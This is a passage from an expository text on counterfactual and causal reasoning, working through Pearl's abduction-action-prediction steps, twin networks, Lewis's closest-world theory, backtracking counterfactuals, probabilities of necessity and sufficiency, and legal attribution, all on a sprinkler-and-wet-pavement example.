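1. **Abduction:** update the probabilities of the background variables, given what happened.
2. **Action:** replace the equation for the variable in the supposition with its supposed value.
3. **Prediction:** calculate the outcome in the changed model, using the updated probabilities.

*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes the three steps in terms of time. Abduction explains the past, intervention changes the course of events just enough to fit the supposition, and prediction works out what follows.

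### The three steps on the pavement

Four combinations of season and rain could lie behind a running sprinkler and a wet pavement:

| Season | Rain | Joint probability with sprinkler on, pavement wet | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | no | 0.3240 | 0.788 |
| Dry | yes | 0.0396 | 0.096 |
| Rainy | no | 0.0180 | 0.044 |
| Rainy | yes | 0.0297 | 0.072 |
| Total | | 0.4113 | 1 |

The probability of the dry season is therefore 0.884, and the probability of rain is 0.168. Abduction also updates the probability of B, the background variable for whether rain would get through to the pavement. If it rained, at least one of A and B must have been true for the pavement to be wet, so the probability of B rises from 0.9 to 0.9 / 0.99 = 0.909.

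The action step replaces the sprinkler's equation with "sprinkler = off". The pavement's equation stays as it was, but with the sprinkler off it reduces to:

wet = rain and B

The prediction is then 0.168 × 0.909 = 0.153. The pavement would probably have been dry.

This probability reflects what the owner doesn't know about the actual day. It drops to 0 if he learns that no rain fell and rises to 0.909 if he learns that rain did fall. Someone who knew every background variable could answer with certainty. Kiesel and colleagues use a sprinkler model with fewer unknowns. Their sprinkler runs only in spring or summer and always wets the road when it runs. If it is on, the season must be spring or summer, and the wet road gives no further evidence about rain. Their answer is therefore the chance of rain in those seasons, 0.1.

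### Three answers to one question

We now have three probabilities for a wet pavement with the sprinkler off:

| The sprinkler | Probability of rain | Probability that rain would wet the pavement | Probability of a wet pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| We see it off | 0.509 | 0.9 | 0.458 |
| Someone switches it off | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| It was on with the pavement wet, and we suppose it off | 0.168 | 0.909 | 0.153 |

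The first answer exceeds the second because seeing the sprinkler off is evidence of the rainy season, but switching it off is not.

Most of the gap between the second answer and the third comes from the sprinkler too. On days when the sprinkler is on, the season is usually dry, and the probability of rain is 0.156. If we knew only that the sprinkler was on, the probability that the pavement would have been wet with the sprinkler off would be 0.156 × 0.9 = 0.140. Learning that the pavement was wet raises this slightly, to 0.153, because rain may have helped to wet it.

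The second answer, 0.315, is a weighted average over two kinds of day. On the 55% of days when the sprinkler is off anyway, the pavement is wet with probability 0.458. On the other 45%, it would have been wet with probability 0.140 if someone had switched the sprinkler off.

We can infer something about the season from the sprinkler's actual value, "on", because the season influenced it. The counterfactual question also involves a supposed value, "off", which we impose from outside the model and which is therefore not evidence about the season. A plain intervention involves only an imposed value, so we can't learn about the season from it.

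The first step keeps the past fixed because the sprinkler affects neither the season nor the rain. Whatever they were that morning, they would have been the same with the sprinkler off. We don't know what they were, so we use their updated probabilities. If we went back to their original probabilities, we would get 0.315 again, which is the probability for a typical day.

The three answers can differ much more than they do for the pavement. In the hypothetical drug example of Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, but only 25% would survive if everyone took it. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2023), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, ask about patients who did not take it and died. Of 10,000 patients, 4,830 are in this group, including 105 who were naturally resistant. The drug saves only resistant patients, so 105 of the 4,830, or 2.17%, would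 have survived with it.

*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives an extreme example of the difference between predicting an action's effect and working out what would have happened. A room contains oxygen half the time, and someone strikes a match exactly when oxygen is present. An experimenter who strikes matches regardless will start a fire half the time. But if there was no fire on a particular occasion, the room had no oxygen, so striking a match would not have started one.

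The answer also depends on how much of the evidence is used in the first step. In another version, Pearl makes the match and the oxygen independent, each present half the time, and finds that a match would have started a fire with probability 1/3. That calculation uses only the fact that there was no fire. If we also know that nobody struck a match, the absence of fire gives no information about oxygen, and the probability is 1/2.

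### The twin network

Abduction makes the background variables dependent on one another. With the sprinkler on and the pavement wet, B has a probability of 0.902. If A was also false, B must be true, because only rain could have wetted the pavement. A program that followed the three steps literally would have to store a probability for every combination of background variables. Balke and Pearl removed the need for this in 1994 with the twin network, which carries out all three steps in one graph.

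A twin network has two copies of the model's observed variables, one for what happened and one for what we suppose. The copies share their background variables. With asterisks for the supposed day, the pavement has two equations:

- wet = (sprinkler on and A) or (rain and B)
- wet\* = (sprinkler\* on and A) or (rain\* and B)

We set sprinkler\* to "off" and delete the arrow into it. We then enter the observations on the actual side, a running sprinkler and a wet pavement, and compute the probability of wet\*. This last step is ordinary updating, so any program that answers questions of association can do it.

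Since the sprinkler affects neither the season nor the rain, their two copies always agree and we can merge them. Three paths then connect the observations to the supposed pavement:

- sprinkler ← season → rain → wet\*
- wet ← rain → wet\*
- wet ← B → wet\*

Evidence along the first path lowers the answer from 0.315 to 0.140, and the other two paths help raise it to 0.153. No path leads from sprinkler\* back to the season, because we deleted the arrow.

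Doubling a graph could make the calculation much slower, because the time that standard algorithms take grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how densely its variables are connected. Han and colleagues proved that a twin network's treewidth is at most twice that of the original graph, plus one. Answering a counterfactual query therefore takes at most roughly the square of the time needed for an ordinary query, provided that we know all the equations and the probabilities of the background variables. In their tests on random models, the average gap was smaller than this bound.

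Their worked example is a half adder, a circuit that adds two one-digit binary numbers and has one output for the sum and another for the carry. One input is on and the other off, yet both outputs are off, so the gate that computes the sum must be faulty. An engineer wants to know whether the circuit would give the right outputs with both inputs on. The twin network treats whether each gate works as a background variable, so it can use what the fault reveals about the gates to work out the outputs in the hypothetical case.

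Kiesel and colleagues built the twin network into ProbLog, a programming language in which facts hold with stated probabilities. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) analyses how much computation the second copy adds and proposes a method that uses a single world.

### What the equations add to the tables

Pearl and Russell state that the graph and the tables are not enough to compute a counterfactual about the sprinkler. That is strictly true, but with the figures used here they come very close. Without rain or the sprinkler the pavement stays dry, so only rainy days matter. On those days, rain alone would wet the pavement 90% of the time, and rain and the sprinkler together 99% of the time. We need to know how often *both* statements are true of the same day, which the table does not give. If they have probabilities p and q, they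 are both true with a probability between:

- p + q − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- the smaller of p and q

For the pavement, this gives a range of 0.89 to 0.9. We divide by 0.99, because we know the pavement was wet, and multiply by the 0.168 probability of rain. The answer must lie between 0.151 and 0.153.

The model with A and B gives the top of the range because its sprinkler never keeps the pavement dry. The alternative equation with the single background variable U also gives the top. The bottom would require that, on one rainy day in a hundred, rain alone would have wetted the pavement but rain and the sprinkler together would not.

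A structural equation thus adds information about how a variable would respond to different causes *on the same occasion*. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) shows what difference this makes with the example of a party. Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and 10% of those she misses. Neither is at tonight's party. Would Bob have come if Ann had?

On any given night Bob must be in one of four dispositions. He would come whatever Ann did, stay away whatever she did, do the same as Ann, or do the opposite. Balke and Pearl call the variable that records the disposition a response-function variable. The table fixes the sum of the probabilities of "always" and "opposite" at 0.1, and the sum of "always" and "same" at 0.9. If the probability of "opposite" is t, the others follow:

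| Disposition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always comes | 0.1 − t |
| Never comes | 0.1 − t |
| Same as Ann | 0.8 + t |
| Opposite of Ann | t |

Since both are absent, Bob's disposition tonight is either "same" or "never", and he would have come if Ann had with probability (0.8 + t) / 0.9, where t is the probability that he is disposed to do the opposite of what she does. If he breaks his usual pattern only when he is angry with Ann, and then does the opposite of what she does, t is 0.1 and he would certainly have come. If his responses to her presence and absence are independent, t is 0.01 and the probability is 90%. If he never does the opposite of what she does, t is 0 and the probability is 88.9%.

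This range is narrow because Bob is predictable. Pearl's *Sufficient Causes* describes a game in which a player wins a dollar for guessing a fair coin correctly and loses a dollar otherwise. Either guess wins half the time. A player who wins by guessing heads can be sure that tails would have lost. But suppose the organiser ignored the guess and paid out whenever the coin landed heads. The table would be the same, but the winning player would have won with either guess. When p and q are both 0.5, the tables are consistent with any answer from 0 to 1, and no experiment on the guesses could narrow that range.

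Researchers therefore look for assumptions that determine counterfactuals without specifying the full equations. For the wet pavement, it is enough to assume that the sprinkler never keeps the pavement dry when it would otherwise be wet. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) gives conditions that determine every counterfactual in a model. One set of conditions requires each variable to strictly increase or strictly decrease as its own background variable increases. That suits a measured quantity, such as the depth of a puddle, better than a pavement that is either wet or dry. These assumptions are about how the mechanism works, so anyone who uses them has to justify them with knowledge of sprinklers or parties.

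### Lewis's closest worlds

In 1973, before Pearl's work on counterfactuals, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. The theory needs a standard of closeness. The philosopher Kit Fine objected in 1975 with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war." People accept this sentence as true, yet a world where he presses the button and a disconnected wire prevents the war looks far more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war.

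Lewis responded with a ranking, which Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2026), in *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, set beside Pearl's three steps. The closest world should satisfy these aims, in order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing.

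By this ranking, the closest world with the sprinkler off matches ours until just before the sprinkler would have started. A small miracle then stops it, perhaps a fuse that blows for no reason, after which the usual laws hold again. A world in which the sprinkler was off because it was the rainy season would need no miracle, but it would be less close because it would differ from ours for weeks beforehand, and exact match ranks above avoiding small miracles. So the season, the rain and B stay as they were, and the pavement is wet only if rain fell and reached it. On this reading, 0.153 is the probability that "the pavement would have been wet" is true.

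Lewis and Pearl agree about the sprinkler but explain the answer differently. Critics of Lewis complain that he gives no measure of closeness and that it is often unclear what should stay the same across worlds. Pearl starts from mechanisms, replacing Lewis's "elusive" miracles with "mini-surgeries" on equations. He thinks similarity between worlds can be read into the result afterwards. Fine's disconnected wire does not arise in Pearl's account, because pressing the button requires no change to the wire. However, Pearl's method requires someone to supply the equations, whereas Lewis's definition applies even without a model.

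Both theories concern what would have happened if a fact had been different, rather than what did happen if we are wrong about that fact. Pearl illustrates the difference with two sentences that philosophers attribute to Ernest Adams. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because Kennedy is dead. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful. To judge the first, we add a fact to what we know. To judge the second, we change the model and leave Kennedy's fate open. Similarly, if the owner was mistaken and the sprinkler was off this morning, it certainly rained, because the pavement is wet. But if the sprinkler *had* been off, the probability of rain would still have been 0.168.

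Logicians have compared the two theories by asking which inferences they allow. Galles and Pearl, in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), studied three principles:

- **Effectiveness:** if we set a variable to a value, it has that value.
- **Composition:** if setting X would give W a certain value anyway, also setting W to that value changes nothing else.
- **Reversibility:** if setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y equals y without either intervention.

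They proved that the first two, together with basic logic, yield every valid inference about acyclic models. Both also hold in Lewis's theory, so they concluded that acyclic models add no restrictions beyond those of Lewis's theory. Reversibility matters only in systems with feedback, and Lewis's theory does not guarantee it.

In 2013 Joseph Halpern, who had extended the axioms to a wider class of models, found that the argument had left out a relevant axiom. The axiom contains "or", which Galles and Pearl's formal language lacked. Acyclic models are still a special case of Lewis's theory, but some models with feedback are not, even when their equations always have exactly one solution. In the same year, Jiji Zhang worked out which causal models obey Lewis's principles.

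The differences grow once the language allows more complicated suppositions. An intervention sets a variable to a particular value, so it is unclear which equation to replace for "if the sprinkler had been off or the nozzle had pointed the wrong way". Rachael Briggs extended the causal theory to such sentences in 2012 and found that modus ponens, the inference from "if A then C" and "A" to "C", can fail. Suppose a timer has turned the sprinkler on. If someone had set the sprinkler to "on", it would have stayed on even if the timer had been broken. The sprinkler is on, but it would not be on if the timer had been broken. In Lewis's theory the inference always holds, because when A is true, the closest world in which A is true is our own.

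In a 2023 talk, the logician Alexandru Baltag said that the relationship between interventions and Lewis's conditionals "has remained murky". He said the confusion affected the papers by Galles and Pearl, Halpern, Briggs and Zhang, among others. It does not change the answer for the sprinkler, where the supposition sets one variable in an acyclic model.

### Changing the past to fit the supposition

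A neighbour might answer the owner differently, "If your sprinkler had been off, it would have been because this was the rainy season, so the pavement might well have been wet anyway." This is a backtracking counterfactual, which keeps every equation and changes the background conditions until they produce the supposed fact. Lewis and Pearl instead keep the background conditions and override a law (Lewis) or an equation (Pearl). In a deterministic model, supposing a different fact requires changing either the conditions or the equations.

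Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) made the neighbour's reasoning precise in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. Unlike Pearl's, their method needs a rule that gives the probability of each supposed set of background conditions for each actual set. They infer the supposed background conditions from both the observations and the supposition, then predict the outcome with the original equations.

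The answer depends on the rule relating the supposed conditions to the actual ones. If the two are independent, the observations are irrelevant, and the probability of a wet pavement is 0.458, as if we had seen the sprinkler off on another day. In 2015, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed a less extreme rule. Each background variable keeps its actual value with probability s, which they call stability, and is otherwise redrawn from its usual probabilities.

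To apply this rule to the pavement, we need to specify more of the model. We let separate background variables determine whether the owner would water in a dry season (probability 0.8) and in a rainy one (0.1), and whether rain would fall in each. If s is close to 1, we can ignore cases in which two variables change. The sprinkler could then have been off either because the season was different or because the owner decided not to water.

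Suppose first that the actual season is dry, which has probability 0.884. A fresh draw makes the season rainy with probability 0.5, and the owner would then leave the sprinkler off with probability 0.9, which gives this route a weight of 0.884 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.398. A fresh draw of his dry-season decision leaves the sprinkler off with probability 0.2, for a weight of 0.884 × 0.2 = 0.177. Doing the same for an actual rainy season and rescaling the four weights to add up to 1 gives:

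| Actual season | Supposed season | What changed | Share | Probability of a wet pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Rainy | season | 0.576 | 0.541 |
| Dry | Dry | owner's decision | 0.256 | 0.099 |
| Rainy | Rainy | owner's decision | 0.151 | 0.566 |
| Rainy | Dry | season | 0.017 | 0.091 |

The average is 0.424, nearly three times the 0.153 that Pearl's procedure gives. When s is 0.5, the average is 0.438. If s is 1, there is no answer, because the actual background conditions and the unchanged equations force the sprinkler to be on.

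In this calculation, the shares for an actual dry season add up to 0.832, although the observations alone gave it a probability of 0.884. Supposing that the sprinkler was off has changed our estimate of the actual season, even though a supposition gives us no new information about it. This can't happen in Pearl's procedure, because only the observations enter the first step.

The two readings can also give opposite answers. In one of Pearl's standard examples, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. If we ask what would have happened had the first rifleman not shot, Pearl's procedure leaves the order in place, so the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner still dies. On the backtracking reading, the first rifleman would have held his fire only if the court had given no order, so the prisoner would have lived.

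Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer their account as a complement to Pearl's, for other questions. Backtracking works well for diagnosis, where we ask what would have to have been different in the past for the present to be different. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that historians reason this way too, since they look for plausible earlier conditions that would have led to the supposed event.

Backtracking is less useful for finding out what a cause did. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking answers whenever their equations have the same solutions, even if their arrows differ. If fire and smoke always occur together, the backtracking answer is that there would have been no fire without smoke, whether fire causes smoke, smoke causes fire or something else causes both. An owner who wants to know whether leaving the sprinkler off would have kept the pavement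 dry therefore needs Pearl's 0.153, because the neighbour's 0.424 includes rain that turning off a sprinkler cannot cause.

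## Deciding whether a cause was responsible for an effect

A homeowner who finds the pavement wet can ask whether the sprinkler was on and whether the sprinkler made the pavement wet. Both questions go from an effect back to a cause, but diagnosis answers only the first. If she saw the sprinkler running that morning, she already has that answer, but she still doesn't know whether the sprinkler was responsible, because rain may also have fallen and might have wet the pavement without the sprinkler.

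Lawyers use the "but for" test for this kind of responsibility, asking whether the pavement would have been dry but for the sprinkler. Given that the sprinkler was on and the pavement was wet, the probability that it would have been wet without the sprinkler was 0.153, so the sprinkler was responsible with probability 1 − 0.153 = 0.847. If the householder doesn't know whether the sprinkler was on, she multiplies this by the diagnostic probability that it was, 0.620, which gives 0.525. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, use the same product in a child-protection case. An infant has had a life-threatening episode, and the doctors don't know whether anyone abused the child or, if so, whether the abuse caused the episode.

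### Effects of causes and causes of effects

John Stuart Mill separated the study of the effects of causes from the study of the causes of effects in 1843, and he thought the effects of causes much easier to study. Paul Holland drew a similar distinction for statisticians in 1986 and recommended that they concentrate on the effects of causes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, divide questions about individual cases into four kinds. Their example is a woman who takes a drug and may develop diabetes, but the division works equally well for the pavement:

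| Kind of question | On the pavement | Rung | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The sprinkler is on. Is the pavement wet? | Association | 0.914 |
| Backcasting | The pavement is wet. Was the sprinkler on? | Association | 0.620 |
| Decision | Will the pavement be wet if I switch the sprinkler on? | Intervention | 0.9315 |
| Attribution | The sprinkler was on and the pavement is wet. Was it the sprinkler? | Counterfactuals | 0.847 |

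Dawid and Musio think people since Laplace have misused the word "causes" in describing Bayes' rule as giving "the probabilities of causes". Even if we conclude from a woman's diabetes that she took the drug, something else may have made her ill. In a question of attribution, we already know that she took the drug and that she has diabetes, so there is no unknown event to assign a probability to. We still don't know how the two events are related. Dawid rejects counterfactuals for predicting the effects of actions but accepts that attribution needs them.

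Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens suggested in 2013 treating "why" questions as prompts for new models. People tend to ask why when something doesn't fit what they expected. Suppose the pavement is wet on far more mornings than rain and the sprinkler can account for. The householder looks for a missing variable, such as a broken pipe, and then tests its effect. Her question about the causes of an effect has led to one about the effects of a cause, which statisticians know how to answer. This approach is close to what Peirce meant by abduction. It helps explain a puzzling pattern, but it doesn't help her decide which cause was responsible on a particular morning when her model already includes every relevant cause.

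### Necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defined three probabilities of causation in 1999. In the table, x means the sprinkler is on and y means the pavement is wet. A prime negates a statement, and a subscript gives the supposed state of the sprinkler.

| Probability of | Notation | On the pavement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | P(y′_x′\|x, y) | It was on and the pavement was wet. Would the pavement have been dry with it off? | 0.847 |
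| Sufficiency | P(y_x\|x′, y′) | It was off and the pavement was dry. Would the pavement have been wet with it on? | 0.9 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | P(y_x, y′_x′) | On a typical day, would the pavement be wet with it on and dry with it off? | 0.617 |

The probability of sufficiency is 0.9 because a dry pavement shows that rain did not wet it, so the sprinkler would have had to wet it alone. The third probability combines the other two. The sprinkler makes the difference on 0.847 of the days when it is on and the pavement is wet, and on 0.9 of the days when it is off and the pavement is dry. These two kinds of day have frequencies of 0.4113 and 0.298, so the third probability is 0.4113 × 0.847 + 0.298 × 0.9 = 0.617.

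Courts usually care about necessity, because they ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Sufficiency matters more to a health official who wants to know how many healthy people would fall ill if exposed to something.

### Bounds from a diary and an experiment

The values in the table come from the pavement's equation, which people rarely have. Suppose that the householder has only a diary of the sprinkler and the pavement, along with the results of the owner's coin-tossing experiment. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out what such data can show. In 10,000 typical days, the diary would contain:

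| | Wet | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 4,113 | 387 | 4,500 |
| Sprinkler off | 2,520 | 2,980 | 5,500 |

In the experiment, the pavement was wet on 31.5% of the days when the coin kept the sprinkler off. If the sprinkler had been off on all 10,000 days, the pavement would have been wet on 3,150 of them. The diary records 2,520 days when the sprinkler was off and the pavement was wet. The other 630 must be among the 4,500 days when the sprinkler was on, but the data don't show which ones.

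If all 630 were among the 4,113 wet days, the sprinkler was necessary on the remaining 3,483, or 84.7%. At the other extreme, 387 of them were the days when the pavement was dry with the sprinkler on. Only 243 then fall among the wet days, and the sprinkler was necessary on 3,870 of those, or 94.1%. The probability of necessity must lie between 0.847 and 0.941. In general, it is at least

(P(y) − P(y|do(x′))) / P(x, y)

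and at most

(P(y′|do(x′)) − P(x′, y′)) / P(x, y)

except that it can't be below 0 or above 1. Tian and Pearl found these limits by searching every combination of responses that fits the data, so nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions. They also showed that if there may be confounding, the diary alone and the experiment alone each allow any value from 0 to 1.

Wu and Wang explain in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) that a larger experiment would not settle whether a cause was responsible for an effect, because it could not show both outcomes for the same day, with and without the cause.

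The upper limit of 0.941 requires some days when the pavement was dry with the sprinkler on but would have been wet with it off. Monotonicity rules out such days by assuming that the sprinkler never keeps the pavement dry. All 630 days must then be among the wet ones, and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.847. This matches 1 − 0.153 because the equation with A and B satisfies monotonicity.

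Data can refute monotonicity but can't prove it. If it holds, the pavement must be wet at least as often with the sprinkler always on (93.15%) as in the diary (66.33%), and at least as often in the diary as with the sprinkler always off (31.5%). The figures meet both conditions, but they could also do so if monotonicity were false. For example, a neighbour might occasionally cover the pavement when he saw the sprinkler running, which on a rainy day would keep off the rain as well. Epidemiologists call the assumption "no prevention". It is doubtful for many drugs, because a drug that harms some patients may protect others from the same harm.

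### Using more of what is known

Recording another variable can narrow the range without assuming monotonicity. Dawid and Musio calculate bounds separately for each value of the variable, then average them, weighting each value by its probability in cases like the one at hand. If the diary includes rain, the upper limit for the sprinkler drops from 0.941 to 0.849, while the lower limit stays at 0.847. This matches the earlier range of 0.151 to 0.153 for a pavement that would have been wet anyway. Recording the season instead lowers the upper limit only to 0.940, because the season does not determine whether it rained, and also leaves the lower limit unchanged. The lower limit would rise if the sprinkler made a wet pavement more likely for some values of the recorded variable and less likely for others.

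Knowing about an intermediate step also helps. If the cause acts only through that step, and researchers have observed the step in their data but not in the case at hand, the upper limit can fall but the lower limit does not change.

Earlier methods that used this kind of knowledge usually needed a complete causal graph and variables with only two values. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, remove both requirements. They treat each piece of knowledge as a constraint and compute the smallest and largest probabilities that satisfy all the constraints. For example, their method can use one study that recorded the season and another that recorded the rain, even if no study recorded both. In their simulations, the bounds were consistently tighter than Tian and Pearl's.

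Calculating bounds for people of a particular age or medical history requires plenty of data on such people. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes learning how the bounds vary among groups with enough data and using that pattern to predict the bounds for groups with too little. These predictions depend on the pattern holding in those groups too, so they lack the guarantee of Tian and Pearl's bounds.

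### Doubling the risk

In 2014, more than three thousand women in the United States sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. They had to establish both that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused theirs (specific causation). According to Dawid and Musio, the court found that the women had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams, but was willing to consider it for 80 milligrams. It found no proof of specific causation in the two test cases, and Pfizer won.

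In civil cases, specific causation usually has to be more likely than not. Courts have often accepted a relative risk above two as meeting this standard, where the relative risk is the probability of the harm with exposure divided by the probability without it. If there is no confounding, the lower limit on the probability of necessity simplifies to:

1 − 1 / relative risk

This lower bound exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds two. Dawid and colleagues illustrate the formula with a hypothetical trial in which 30% of headaches disappear within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. The relative risk is 2.5, so if Ann took aspirin and recovered, the probability that the aspirin caused her recovery is at least 60%.

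They also discuss benfluorex, a diabetes drug sold in France as Mediator, which the authorities withdrew after evidence that it damaged heart valves. A study of over a million diabetic patients found that those who took it were 3.1 times as likely to be hospitalized with valve disease as those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 4.0. By the formula, if a patient took the drug and developed valve disease, the probability that the drug caused it is at least 68%, and the confidence interval for that lower limit runs from 58% to 75%. For this to apply to a particular plaintiff, the study must be free of confounding and she must be comparable to the patients in it. Her decision to take the drug must also provide no information about her risk beyond what the court already knows. The study adjusted only crudely for differences between patients, so the 68% is far from certain.

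A relative risk *below* two does not show that the exposure was probably not responsible. Suppose the recovery rates were 18% with aspirin and 12% without it, a ratio of 1.5. The probability that aspirin was responsible for a recovery among those who took it is then at least one third, but it could be as high as 1. In every hundred people, aspirin could have cured 18 whose headaches would otherwise have lasted, while prolonging the headaches of the 12 who would have recovered without it. A defendant who relies on a low ratio therefore also needs monotonicity, which would make the probability in this example exactly one third.

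Confounding can mislead a court in either direction. In the diary, the pavement is wet 1.995 times as often with the sprinkler on as with it off. The formula gives 0.499, so a claim against the sprinkler would narrowly fail, although the true probability is 0.847. Tian and Pearl give the correction to add when monotonicity holds:

(P(y|x′) − P(y|do(x′))) / P(x, y)

For the sprinkler this is 0.348, which makes up the difference. In the opposite direction, rain is 3.3 times as common on days when the sprinkler is off as on days when it is on, but leaving the sprinkler off never causes rain.

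Relying on an experiment alone can be just as misleading. In a hypothetical lawsuit that Tian and Pearl describe, Mr A chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 patients per thousand died with the drug and 14 without it, and the formula puts the drug's responsibility at only 12.5%. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. Apart from sampling error, the drug was certainly responsible for Mr A's death.

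Mr B did not take the drug, survived, and is thinking of starting. His risk of dying if he does is a probability of sufficiency. If everyone took the drug, 32 of the 2,000 would die, including the two users who did die. The other 30 must be non-users. All 30 could be among the 972 non-users who survived, so his risk is at most 3.1%. At least two of the 30 must be among those survivors, because only 28 non-users died, so his risk is at least 0.2%. The trial's 1.6% is the risk for patients in general and doesn't account for the evidence that Mr B survived without the drug. The calculation assumes that his susceptibility has not changed since.

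A court has to decide which alternative to compare with what happened, and it can't settle this with statistics. American states sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, arguing that the companies had concealed the dangers. One possible defence was that smokers die early, so a warning would have lengthened their lives and might have raised the states' costs. Courts usually refused to hear this argument. Dawid and colleagues report that the courts instead compared what happened with a world where people lived exactly as long but in better health. This held life expectancy fixed, even though smoking affects it.

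### When two causes each suffice

*Causality and Association* (2007) reports that Australian legislation requires a breach of duty to have been "a necessary condition of the occurrence of the harm". This is the "but for" test, and it gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. *Causes and Explanations* gives the example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down shortly before fire B would have. The house would have burned down without fire A, so fire A fails the test, but most people would say it destroyed the house.

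The same problem affects the 630 days when the sprinkler was on and the pavement would have been wet without it. In the model with A and B, rain wetted the pavement on all of these days. The sprinkler missed the pavement on 63 of them. On the other 567 it wetted the pavement too, and either the sprinkler or the rain would have been enough alone. By the probability of necessity, the sprinkler is not responsible on any of the 630 days.

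Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause keeps the "but for" test but applies it while holding other facts fixed. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it to three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, possibly empty, the effect would not have happened if we had changed the cause and held those variables at their actual values.
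3. No smaller part of the cause meets the first two conditions.

In Halpern's main example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead. But Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and change only Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. No fact we could hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. The model must include a variable for whether each rock hits, because variables for only the throws and the bottle wouldn't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's.

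Water from both the rain and the sprinkler reached the pavement on 567 days, so on those days there is no intermediate fact to hold fixed. The pavement would have been dry only if we changed both the sprinkler and the rain. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the pair is therefore a cause and the sprinkler is only part of one. Under the two earlier versions, the sprinkler is a cause in its own right, because they also allow us to suppose that the rain had not fallen.

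That freedom led to implausible results in other cases. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unused gun was a cause of the death, because we could imagine the second man shooting and the third man not. The 2005 revision blocked this result, but it still counted an antidote as a cause of someone's survival when nobody had poisoned him. The 2015 version counts the antidote only as part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Some people object even to this, and Halpern suggests also considering how normal the imagined situation is. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

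Researchers continue to revise the definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on Halpern's 2015 version and describes an alternative by Sander Beckers, in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together are enough for the effect. In 2025 Beckers extended his work to models in which the causes do not fully determine the effect. By his definition, the sprinkler is a cause on the 567 days, because the running sprinkler and a well-aimed nozzle together are enough to wet the pavement and the nozzle alone is not. Adding the 3,483 days when the sprinkler was necessary makes it a cause on 4,050 of the 4,113 wet days when it was on, or 98.5%, compared with 84.7% under the "but for" test.

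## Why data from one rung do not settle the next

Even with a long diary and a perfect experiment on the sprinkler and the pavement, the probability that the sprinkler was necessary for a wet pavement could lie anywhere between 0.847 and 0.941. Such gaps are normal, as Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2020 with their causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural model, complete knowledge of one rung leaves some questions on the next rung open.

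### Three languages

To make this exact, they define a formal language for each rung. Statements in all three are inequalities between sums and products of probabilities, combined with "and", "or" and "not". The languages differ only in the probabilities they allow. In the last column of the table, wet_on means that the pavement is wet if we set the sprinkler to "on".

| Rung | Probabilities allowed | On the pavement |
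|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y): variables have certain values | P(on, wet) = 0.4113 |
| Intervention | also P(y_x): variables would have certain values if we set X to x | P(wet_on) = 0.9315 |
| Counterfactuals | also P(y_x, z_w): several such conditional statements hold together | P(wet_on, dry_off) = 0.617 |

The probability in the last row combines two suppositions that cannot both come true on the same day, so no experiment can measure it directly. Wu and Wang use this to distinguish the upper rungs. Randomisation supplies the separate distribution of the outcome under each treatment. That is enough to answer a question of intervention, but most counterfactual questions require the joint distribution of the outcomes under different treatments, which randomisation does not supply.

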